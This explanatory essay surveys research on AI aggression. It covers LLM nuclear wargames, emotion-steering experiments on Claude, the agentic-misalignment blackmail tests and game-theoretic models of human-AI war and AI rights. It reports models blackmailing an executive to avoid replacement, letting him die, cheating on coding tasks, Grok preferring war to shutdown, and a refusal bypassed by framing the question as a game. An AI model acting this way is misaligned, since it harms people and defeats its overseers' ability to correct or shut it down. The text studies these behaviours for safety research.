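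They also tested pressure by adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not clearly rise for the other five models. These changes are small compared with how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed under Payne's deadlines. A threat to survival does not seem to make language models choose nuclear weapons in every setting.

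The country a model was advising made more difference. Across all the models, nuclear recommendations averaged 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real policy, since some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Answers also varied when Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times. A model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. Scale AI, which helped to build the benchmark, warns in its summary, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), against reading the results as a verdict on any one model.

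Nationality also mattered in an informal test of newer models. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked them whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the other civilians were American, in 21 when they came from an invented country, and in 27 when they were Chinese. The number of lives was always the same, so a simple count of gains and losses cannot explain the difference. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

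### Acting for someone else

The resource view does not depend on where a goal comes from. This matters because a defender of the motive view could object that these models attacked only because people told them to win. Touchent told them that their leaders expected a victory, and Payne made defeat sound catastrophic. But Russell's robot was also given its goal of fetching coffee by someone else. If a model will destroy a defenceless rival to complete a task that somebody else set, it can be dangerous without ambitions of its own.

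The objection is stronger against Payne's study, because his prompts supplied motives as well as goals. He described one leader as ambitious, unpredictable and concerned with prestige and his personal legacy, which resembles the alpha-male psychology that Pinker says people project onto machines. Gemini, playing this leader, called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". Payne points out that each model kept its own style whichever state it led, so the description did not fully determine their behavior. But it may still have encouraged the models to act like leaders in a Cold War story.

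Touchent's prompt avoids this problem because it gives Alpha's leaders no personality. The explanations for launching that he reproduces mention certainty, control and the absence of retaliation, and express no hatred of Beta. These launches are the closest the studies come to an attack made purely as a means to an end.

Touchent also presented the decision to the models as a move in a board game, because several of them, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. These refusals are evidence that the models would be more restrained if the consequences appeared real, but it is worrying that describing the decision as a game was enough to get around them. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that open-ended wargames are useful for exposing failures in models that might influence real decisions, but should not guide policy without a safety case that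 others can check.

None of these models stood to gain the territory or the oranium, so the studies provide little evidence about whether an AI would start a conflict to gain resources for itself. Only one result comes closer. Fitoussi reports that Grok, xAI's model, would rather take its country to war than be switched off. An informal test on a personal blog is weak evidence for such a serious claim, but researchers could repeat it with more models and more runs.

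Payne also suggests that models may use nuclear weapons readily because they do not feel the fear of nuclear war that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If he is right, a machine without emotions could be more dangerous than a person in the same position, because it would lack fear as well as anger. Claude Opus's restraint when it was not losing suggests that something other than fear can hold a model back, at least until it is about to lose.

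## Anger and desperation in language models

Payne suggests that language models escalate because they do not feel fear, which assumes that they have nothing like emotions. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains patterns of activity that correspond to fear, anger, desperation and many other emotions. When they strengthened or weakened some of these patterns, an early version of the model became more or less likely to blackmail a man who planned to replace it. Because the stakes stayed the same, the experiment can separate the effect of an emotion-like state from the effect of what the model stood to gain. Research on crickets and human bargaining suggests looking for two opposite effects, since anger can drive a fight in some conditions and prevent one in others.

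### How motivation works in crickets

Male crickets fight in stages, from fencing with their antennae to wrestling and biting. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* (Stevenson and Rillich, 2012) proposes that a cricket keeps fighting as long as its motivation exceeds the running total of what its opponent has done to it, and flees once the total is higher. This motivation depends on octopamine, the insect counterpart of noradrenaline. Both winning a fight and occupying a burrow, which shelters a male and helps him attract females, strengthen the motivation. Drugs that block octopamine's receptors cancel both effects.

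Suppose each blow or threat from a rival adds 1 to the total. A cricket with a motivation of 10 leaves after the eleventh, while one that owns a burrow and has a motivation of 15 stays until the sixteenth. Neither cricket has to compare its strength with its rival's, because a stronger rival adds to the total faster.

Experiments with handicapped crickets support the idea of a running total. When Stevenson and Rillich's group disabled the mouthparts of both males, fights became longer and fiercer because neither male could do much to discourage the other. Blinded males beat males with disabled mouthparts 98% of the time. A blinded male could not see his rival's threats and received little physical punishment, so his total hardly rose. Losers usually avoid other males for hours, but they fight again if researchers blacken their eyes.

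The value of a burrow affects a cricket's behaviour through octopamine, so the motive to fight and competition for resources are not rival explanations of why a cricket with a burrow fights. But the motive can also change when the stakes do not. Flying in a stream of air gives crickets nothing new to fight over, yet those that have just flown fight two to three times as long as usual, and losers that have flown recover their aggressiveness within 15 minutes.

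Octopamine has less effect on whether a fight begins. Crickets without it can still perform almost every part of a fight, though researchers usually have to stroke their antennae repeatedly first. Rillich and Stevenson (2015), in *Releasing stimuli and aggression in crickets*, found that drugs acting on octopamine receptors did not change how readily a touch on the antennae triggered a threat display. They concluded that octopamine promotes escalation and persistence. So in crickets, the aggressive motive mostly determines how far a fight goes after something else has started it.

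### Anger as a deterrent

Anger can also prevent fights, because it makes people willing to take revenge even when revenge does them no good. The economist Jack Hirshleifer developed this idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1984), and the economist Robert Frank wrote a book about it, *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that a calm person who has been cheated may see that punishing the cheat isn't worth it. An angry person punishes the cheat anyway, so anyone who expects this has a reason not to cheat.

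*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which Ann can share some money, leaving her with $7 and Bob with $13, or grab a larger amount. If she grabs, Bob can accept $3, leaving Ann with $17, or punish her, leaving both with nothing. If Bob cares only about money, he accepts, because $3 is better than nothing. Ann knows this, so she grabs even if Bob threatens to punish her.

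Dufwenberg and colleagues then add anger. Bob's frustration is the gap between what he expected to get and the most he can still get. If he expected Ann to share, the gap is 13 − 3 = 10. His anger makes Ann's gains painful to him, so accepting is worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17 to him, where *θ* measures how prone he is to anger. Punishing her is worth 0, so he prefers to punish whenever *θ* is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. In that case, Ann does better to share.

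But if Bob expected Ann to grab, he is not frustrated and accepts the $3. With the same people and the same money at stake, the outcome can depend on what Bob expected. A threat can change the outcome, because if Bob has threatened Ann and thinks she believed him, he now expects her to share. In laboratory experiments, threats changed what players expected, led to more punishment of those who grabbed, and deterred others from grabbing.

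Only Bob has to be capable of anger. Ann could be a machine that feels nothing, as long as it correctly predicts what Bob will do.

The threatened party also has to know about the anger. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, people divided money with a partner who demanded either half or 70% of it. When the demand was 70%, the less believable threat, they offered more if they saw the partner looking angry than if they saw a neutral face.

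Steven Pinker, whose phrase about alpha-male psychology became the slogan of the motive view, defended this theory of anger long before the dispute over AI. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) compares anger to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which automatically destroys the world if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. Nobody can talk the machine out of retaliating, so it should be a perfect deterrent, but it deters nobody because the Soviets have kept it secret. Pinker adds that anger can make people fight far out of proportion to the stakes. He cites Frank's remark that with the money Britain spent retaking the Falkland Islands in 1982, it could have given every islander a Scottish castle and a pension for life.

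Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game theory behind Frank's account and ask how much of the account can survive without it. Even if anger did not evolve for this purpose, the example of Ann and Bob shows that removing anger from one side of a conflict can make exploitation more likely.

### Finding emotions inside Claude

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) argues that a model needs some grasp of emotions to make such predictions. Developers then train the model to play the character of a helpful assistant, and it may fill gaps in that character with what it has learned about how people behave.

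To look for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion, then fed the stories back into it. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The researchers identified the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion and called it an emotion vector.

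The researchers checked that these vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user told Claude how much Tylenol they had taken and asked for advice. Only the dose changed between versions. As it became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector weaker. The "angry" vector became active when somebody asked for help getting young, poorer users to spend more. In a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed that it was running out of tokens. A resource shortage can therefore activate this vector even when the prompt doesn't mention desperation.

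Steering means adding one of these vectors to the model's activations as it runs. If *h* is the model's list of activations at some stage and *v* is the vector for desperation, steering replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens desperation and a negative *α* weakens it. The prompt stays the same. Steering is like making a cricket fly before a fight, which changes the cricket's state but not what it can win.

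### Blackmail under desperation and anger

In the main experiment, Claude played Alex, an assistant that handled email at a fictional company. Alex learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive stopped the replacement. The "desperate" vector spiked as Claude noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, and it returned to normal when Claude went back to routine emails.

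In a test scenario, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to be replaced and knew an executive's secret. Without steering, it chose blackmail 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when researchers steered the model towards desperation and away from calm, and fell to 0% when they did the opposite. The scenario was the same in every case. Anthropic says the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

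Anger had a more complicated effect. A moderate increase made Claude more willing to use harm as a means, and blackmail became more common. With a large increase, Claude revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage and gained it nothing. Frank's theory does not explain this disclosure as useful deterrence. Revenge can deter people who know that it will follow if they misbehave, but Claude imposed the punishment before the executive had a chance to give in.

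Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, which gives some support to Payne's idea that fear holds people back in a crisis. Removing an AI's emotions might therefore not make it peaceful, since losing nervousness might make it more dangerous even if losing desperation made it safer.

The effect of desperation was much smaller in an informal repetition with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. *Gemotions* reports that the model chose blackmail 86% of the time without steering, 89% with added desperation, 91% with less calm and 82% with more calm. These differences were all in the expected direction, but the 86% baseline left little room for an increase. Even with 100 runs in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as that between 82% and 91% about 6% of the time.

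Desperation also made Claude more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In some cases, its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while the vector pushed it towards cheating. If a machine can be desperate or angry without showing it in its writing, people may not see an attack coming. Like the secret doomsday machine, such a hidden state would also be useless as a deterrent, because people would not know about it.

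### Are these emotions?

Anthropic calls the patterns "functional emotions" because they affect behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, but it says its findings do not show that Claude feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this phrase goes too far. Emotions, they say, both interpret a situation and reorganise how the mind responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They argue that Claude's vectors change what it writes without any such reorganisation, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure.

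They also doubt that a consistent pattern for each emotion is a sign of real emotion. Studies of the human brain have not found one reliable pattern for fear or for anger, and the patterns vary between people and occasions. A stable "fear" vector looks to them more like knowledge of what the word means.

Their objection bears more on the nature of emotion than on the causes of conflict. The desperate vector made blackmail more likely, so it counts as an aggressive motive in the weaker sense, whether or not it should be called an emotion. But knowledge of meaning offers another explanation for the results, because desperate characters in human stories resort to blackmail more often than calm ones do. Steering may have changed which kind of character Claude was writing instead of giving it a stronger urge to act, though the email would be just as threatening to the executive in either case.

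The states also differ in how long they last. A cricket that wins a fight stays more aggressive for up to 20 minutes. Anthropic found that Claude's emotion vectors mostly reflect the text it is processing at that moment. When Claude writes a story, for example, they follow the characters' feelings and may then return to the assistant's. These vectors are therefore poor evidence that a model could hold a grudge, although a record of past wrongs in its notes might set off the same response again.

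### A threat to the model or to its goal

The blackmail scenario came from Anthropic's earlier experiments in *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers and varied two possible reasons for harming someone. One was a threat that the company would replace the model later that day. The other was a conflict over goals. For example, the researchers might tell the model to serve American interests, then give it information showing that the company was adopting a more global outlook.

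Some models did harm when they faced only the threat, and some when they faced only the conflict. None did when they faced neither. The table gives the blackmail rates for some of the models when they faced both, over 100 runs per model.

| Model | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
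| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

The runs in which the model faced only a goal conflict support the view that conflict requires only competition for resources. The company had promised not to replace the model, so its survival was not at stake, but harming someone could still advance its goal. Russell's hypothetical coffee robot disables people for the same reason.

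The runs in which the model faced only a threat of replacement are harder for the resource view to explain. In these runs, the researchers gave the model no goal of its own and described its replacement as a better system with the same priorities. A machine that cared only about getting the work done would have had no reason to object, since its successor would do it at least as well. Yet the threat alone led some models to act against the company. They behaved as if they had the survival instinct that Zador and LeCun did not expect in a machine. Like the agents in the grid world, they most likely learned this behavior from human writing.

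In the most extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and an automatic alert had gone out to the emergency services. The model could cancel the alert and leave him to die. Most of the models did so in at least some runs. Anthropic called this scenario more artificial than the others, and the results are not a forecast of how often AI would let a person die.

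The ordinary blackmail scenario was contrived too. The researchers wrote the emails to suggest that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the people next in line for the executive's job agreed with him. They did this so that all misbehaviour would take one form and be easier to count. But it also removed every peaceful way out, much as a fig does for the males inside it. Anthropic notes that the models generally preferred ethical means when they had them. The 96% rate is therefore how often Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when it had no peaceful alternative and held a damaging secret.

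Another criticism is that the models may have recognised the scenario as a story and acted out the role it suggested. A test of this idea gave it mixed support. When researchers asked Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was being tested, it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. The opposite would be more likely if it had only been playing along with an obvious fiction. However, what a model writes about its situation may not match what determines its actions.

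Misunderstanding does not explain the harm either. Models often took such actions despite direct instructions not to, and they acknowledged the ethical objections in their written reasoning before going ahead. Pinker's complaint about the paperclip machine, that it is too stupid to know what its makers meant, therefore does not apply to these models.

### Training the behaviour away

In Anthropic's later explanation, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had hardly covered situations in which the model acted on its own. Without guidance for such a situation, the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it had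 partly stopped acting as the character it was trained to be.

The team tried several ways to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across three tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined a similar harmful option, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind that choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

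Training worked even better when the examples were very different from the tests and showed the AI advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma, rather than being tempted itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this text reduced the rate to about 1%, whereas examples that resembled the tests required about 85 million tokens to do as well. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

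Anthropic says no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. This training did not reduce what the models could gain from blackmail, so the change must have come from their dispositions. LeCun could fairly cite this as an example of designers noticing and correcting bad behaviour.

A model that does well on a familiar test may still misbehave in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found newer models from several developers misbehaving in other simulated jobs, for example by altering records or hiding a change to a program's code. These acts are less dramatic than blackmail, and a model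 that had learned to avoid playing the villain in a story might not recognise them as wrong.

### What models with emotion-like states can test

Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot directly test the motive view's claim about machines without anger or hatred, because training on human writing gave the model something that works like anger and desperation. Removing those patterns by steering would not make the model emotionless, since calm is also one of the 171 emotions, and a model steered towards it still draws on human writing about calm characters. The same problem applies to DeepSeek's rates and those of any other model trained on human text. The agents in the apple game are a better test because they learned to attack without any training on text.

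The experiments do test a different part of the motive view, the expectation that a machine will not be aggressive unless somebody makes it so. Claude acquired a state that makes blackmail more likely from its training text, without anyone at Anthropic intending it, and removing the state's effects took deliberate work. The experiments also count against the claim that competition alone is enough for conflict, because the same threat of replacement led to blackmail in 72% of runs or in none, depending on the model's internal state.

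Researchers have not yet shown whether desperation creates a reason to attack or only strengthens an existing one. They could test this by combining the two sets of experiments and steering a model towards desperation when it faces no threat or conflict over goals. If the model still harmed people, desperation would be dangerous by itself. If it harmed them only when it had something to gain, desperation would work more like octopamine in crickets, which affects how far a fight goes but does not start one.

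## The bargaining model of war between humans and AI

Anthropic's blackmail scenario gave Claude no peaceful way to stop its replacement, but in a real dispute, an AI and the people opposing it might be able to make a deal. Political scientists have long studied why states sometimes fail to make such deals. Their standard model includes only the stakes, each side's chance of winning and the losses from fighting. Because it leaves out anger and hatred, we can use it to see whether competition alone is enough to cause a war.

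### Why war is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is destructive and leaves them less to divide. Both sides should therefore do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division they expect the war to produce, and sharing what it would have destroyed.

Suppose an AI and humanity both want a prize worth 1, such as the world's electricity supply. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and the AI would lose 0.1 and humans 0.15 from the fighting, whoever won. The AI can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and humans can expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. These two values are the disagreement point, which is what each side can expect if bargaining fails. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.75 of the electricity is better for both sides than fighting.

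The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two sides' combined costs of fighting, which total 0.25 here. However much both sides want the prize, a deal exists as long as they agree on each side's odds of winning, can divide the prize and can trust each other to keep the bargain, so competition alone does not produce war. Two hawks in the hawk–dove game fight over a prize they could have split, but only because the game gives them no way to negotiate.

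In this model, a peaceful deal can still be bad for people. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.95, humans could expect 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1 from a war, so they would do better to give up all the electricity without a fight. Avoiding war may also require changing the current division of electricity. An AI that owns nothing today but could expect 0.5 from a war has a reason to start one unless people offer it at least that much.

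### How bargaining fails

Both sides may prefer a deal to war and still fail to reach one because they disagree about how likely each is to win. Suppose the AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while humans put it at 0.5. The AI will accept no less than 0.7, and humans will give up no more than 0.65. No deal satisfies both because their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than their combined losses from fighting, 0.25.

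Talking may not resolve a disagreement about each side's strength, because each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak AI would gain by pretending to be strong, so people would have reason to doubt a strong AI that told the truth. The AI could prove its strength by revealing a security flaw that it planned to exploit, but people would then fix the flaw.

People who know they are uncertain about an AI's strength may still do best by risking a war. Suppose they think the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. A strong AI would accept a share of 0.7, and a weak one would accept 0.3. If people offer 0.7, they avoid war and keep 0.3. If they offer 0.3, they keep 0.7 when the AI is weak and get a war worth 0.05 to them when it is strong, for an average of 0.375. The low offer is better on average, although it leads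 to war half the time.

Bargaining can also fail when both sides know the odds exactly, if one of them cannot credibly promise to keep a deal. This commitment problem arises most easily when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the same prize is available in each of two periods, and the AI makes the offers. Humans would win a war with probability 0.6 now but only 0.1 later, and fighting in either period would reduce their payoff by 0.1. A war now decides who gets the prize in both periods, so it is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to humans.

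If humans wait, a war in the second period will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to them, so they will accept an offer of nothing from the AI. The most the AI can give them today is the whole prize, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 to humans, which is less than they would get by attacking.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 0.6 of the prize in each period to war. Humans would get 1.2 instead of 1.1, and the AI would get 0.8, which is what it could expect from war before subtracting its costs. But the AI would have no reason to hand over 0.6 in the second period, when humans could no longer threaten it. Humans therefore start the war, even though they don't hate the AI. Chimpanzees have a similar reason to kill a lone neighbour who might return with companions.

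A smaller shift in power would make peace possible. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 0.3, a later war would still be worth 0.2 to them, and the AI would have to offer them at least that much. Waiting could then be worth up to 1.2 to humans. With these numbers, a peaceful deal is possible as long as humans' later chance of winning is at least 0.2.

Some stakes are also hard to divide. For example, only one side can have the final say over whether an AI stays switched on. If the AI has to get either all of the prize or none of it, neither outcome falls between 0.5 and 0.75. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, lists shared control and side payments under this problem. With a side payment, the side that gives up the prize gets something else in return. The two sides could also draw lots, with the AI having a 60% chance of winning.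 The AI's expected share would then be 0.6 and humans' 0.4, which is better for both than war. But this works only if each side can trust the other's promise to accept a loss.

### Why AI could make deals harder

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that these failures are especially likely between humans and AI. He considers AI systems that have roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours, and that can plan around what we will do. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain.

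Each side would find it hard to judge who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war, and humans and AIs have never fought one. Biological weapons might not harm software, while an AI's best weapons might be digital weapons that nobody has used on a large scale. Developers also have little insight into how their models will pursue a goal, and models can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

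Two sides that are unsure who would win can still reach a deal if they agree on the odds, for example if both put them at 50%. Goldstein gives further reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree about the odds. They may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who regard AI as a docile tool may not take seriously the possibility of losing to it. In the first example, people who were certain of winning would offer the AI at most 0.15, while the AI would demand at least 0.5. Each side might also bluff, as Claude did in Payne's simulated crises, and the other would struggle to check its claims.

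People can study an AI in ways that no state can study its rival. They can run thousands of copies in mock attacks, examine the model's internal activity and keep a record of its training. This should make AI easier to assess than a foreign army, at least while developers still control it. The advantage shrinks if a model recognises the tests and hides what it can do.

Goldstein's argument about shifts in power is stronger, because AI abilities have grown quickly. Models tend to improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data, but they sometimes gain particular abilities suddenly. AI systems that help build their successors could speed up progress further. Goldstein compares the danger to that of 1981, when Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from building a weapon that would have changed the balance of power.

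Sudden jumps in strength are more dangerous than steady growth. A rising power can compensate its rival for a small loss of strength, but perhaps not for a large one, as in the two-period example. Researchers dispute how often AI abilities jump. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. But a country's leaders would react to what they believed about the AI, so even a false impression of a jump could lead them to attack.

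Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. If an AI agreed to a working off-switch, people would be in a stronger position in every later dispute, whereas allowing it to improve itself would strengthen the AI's position. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a little of it would make the AI a little more powerful.

His last concern is how far a war would go once it had started. Human enemies often limit their wars by stopping at conspicuous lines, such as a river, a national border or the first use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points, because each side expects the other to notice them. Goldstein illustrates the problem with these payoffs, giving his side's payoff first in each cell:

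| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but neither wants to be the only one that does. If *q* is the chance that the other side will hold back, then holding back and fighting a limited war is worth 0.4*q*, while fighting a total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better only when *q* is above one half. Focal points help each side become confident enough that the other will hold back.

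Many familiar focal points for limiting war depend on the two sides being alike. An army may spare enemy cities because it wants the enemy to spare its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. Its data centres may be in human cities, so people could not attack it without endangering themselves. Goldstein concludes that a war between humans and AI could escalate to total war even if both sides wanted to limit it.

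### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes reducing disagreement about who would win through better tests of military abilities, more research into how models work internally, war games, and AI systems that weigh evidence as people do. These measures would help with private information but not with commitment problems. In the two-period example, both sides already know the exact odds, and humans attack because of those odds.

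For shifts in power, Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI abilities grow and on the use of AI to improve AI. In the example, a limit that kept humans' later chance of winning at 0.2 or more would make peace possible. But rival companies and countries would all have to observe it, and each would gain by breaking it while the others complied. An AI might also resist the limit for the reason Goldstein gives, that agreeing to it would leave the AI weaker than it could have been.

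His more unusual proposals for creating focal points include separating civilian AIs from military ones, giving AI systems physical bodies, and granting them a territory such as Antarctica, so that a dispute could centre on its borders. He also revives an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, in which each side would announce a price list for attacks. People might declare, for instance, that if the AI destroyed a particular city, it would lose a particular group of computers.

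Giving an AI its own territory could make it easier to bargain with, but also more dangerous. The AI would gain a base, a source of energy and somewhere to build weapons out of sight, which would shift power towards it. Goldstein also proposes giving AIs different designs and loyalties to different countries to make it harder for them to act together, but an AI state would make it easier.

He also hopes democratic institutions could help prevent war, because democracies almost never go to war with each other. That pattern comes from human states, and it may depend on voters having to fight and pay for the wars. AI voters that could restore themselves from backups might have less reason to vote against war.

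### The attack-or-ignore game

Goldstein's remaining proposal is to make peace more profitable through trade, which Salib and Goldstein develop in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026). They argue that current law gives an AI with its own goals almost no reason to cooperate, and they stress that this is dangerous even if the AI isn't evil and doesn't hate humans.

The law treats an AI as its developer's property. If a system shares 40% of the developer's goals, the developer will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The old system has a reason to resist, because its replacement would not pursue the same goals. The developer gets most of the benefit, but everyone else shares the risk that the old system retaliates.

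Salib and Goldstein reduce the situation to a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI, while the AI attacks by stopping humans from pursuing their goals. Both have a reason to make the attack permanent, because a rival that recovers can strike back.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
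| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and likewise for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. The central problem in this prisoner's dilemma is commitment, because neither side can credibly promise not to attack.

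The result depends on the assumption that a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If a successful attack were worth only 2,500, perhaps because it destroyed factories and power stations that the attacker needed, a side that expected the other to stay peaceful would do better to stay peaceful too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model describes what would follow if attacking were worth more than peace, without providing evidence that it is.

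Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A law against deleting AIs would help only in some cases. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying, which is more than it would get from a war. Humans get the other 3,500, which is more than they would get by leaving the AI alone, so both sides prefer the arrangement.

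But if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to share. After giving the AI enough to keep it from fighting, they would have less than 3,000 left, so they would do better to ignore it. An AI that humans ignore does best by attacking. A right not to be deleted also transfers something from humans to the AI, so the AI would have reason to fear that humans would later repeal it.

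### Would an AI rather trade?

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the same rights as companies to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could not enforce a contract in which both sides promised never to attack, because they would not survive the attack, but they could enforce many small trades.

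In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. But the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks, and after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001. Property also gives an AI something to lose, so courts could punish it with fines or bans. These rights increase the value of the future, in the terms of Enquist and Leimar's model of fatal fighting.

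Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, wrote in August 2024 that an earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* matched many of his own thoughts. He has argued that an AI whose values differed from ours would usually prefer trade and compromise to war, because war is wasteful and risky. His argument applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and is a good reply to the claim that conflicting goals make violence inevitable. It is less convincing as a forecast, because Fearon also explained why people sometimes fight even when they would prefer a deal.

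The economist Robin Hanson gave another reason for optimism in 2009. He argued that AIs that rely on property law to keep peace among themselves would put that law at risk if they robbed people. But a group can respect property among its own members while taking it from outsiders, as European settlers did in North America.

Trade seems to help prevent violence between people, but not reliably. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite.

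Their calculation also leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only require more trades, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 99.9% as much as the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000. For the total to exceed 5,000, the percentage has to be above 99.94%. An AI that traded thousands of times a day might easily meet this condition. But if each trade carries a one-in-a-thousand risk that the other side will end the arrangement, that has the same effect as the 99.9% figure, so the benefits of trade depend heavily on trust.

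Even without discounting, each side has to believe that the other will not attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual attack are both stable. Let T be the total value of trading and *q* the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is worth *q*T, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so trading is better when *q* is greater than 1,000/(T − 4,000).

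| Number of trades | Total value to each side (T) | How sure each must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,667 | 14,001 | 10% |

Trade that is barely more valuable than an attack is a poor safeguard, while very valuable trade can continue despite a lot of suspicion. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become very large. They also favour granting AIs rights early, before AIs are dangerous, because people would then be giving up something real, which would show that they meant to cooperate.

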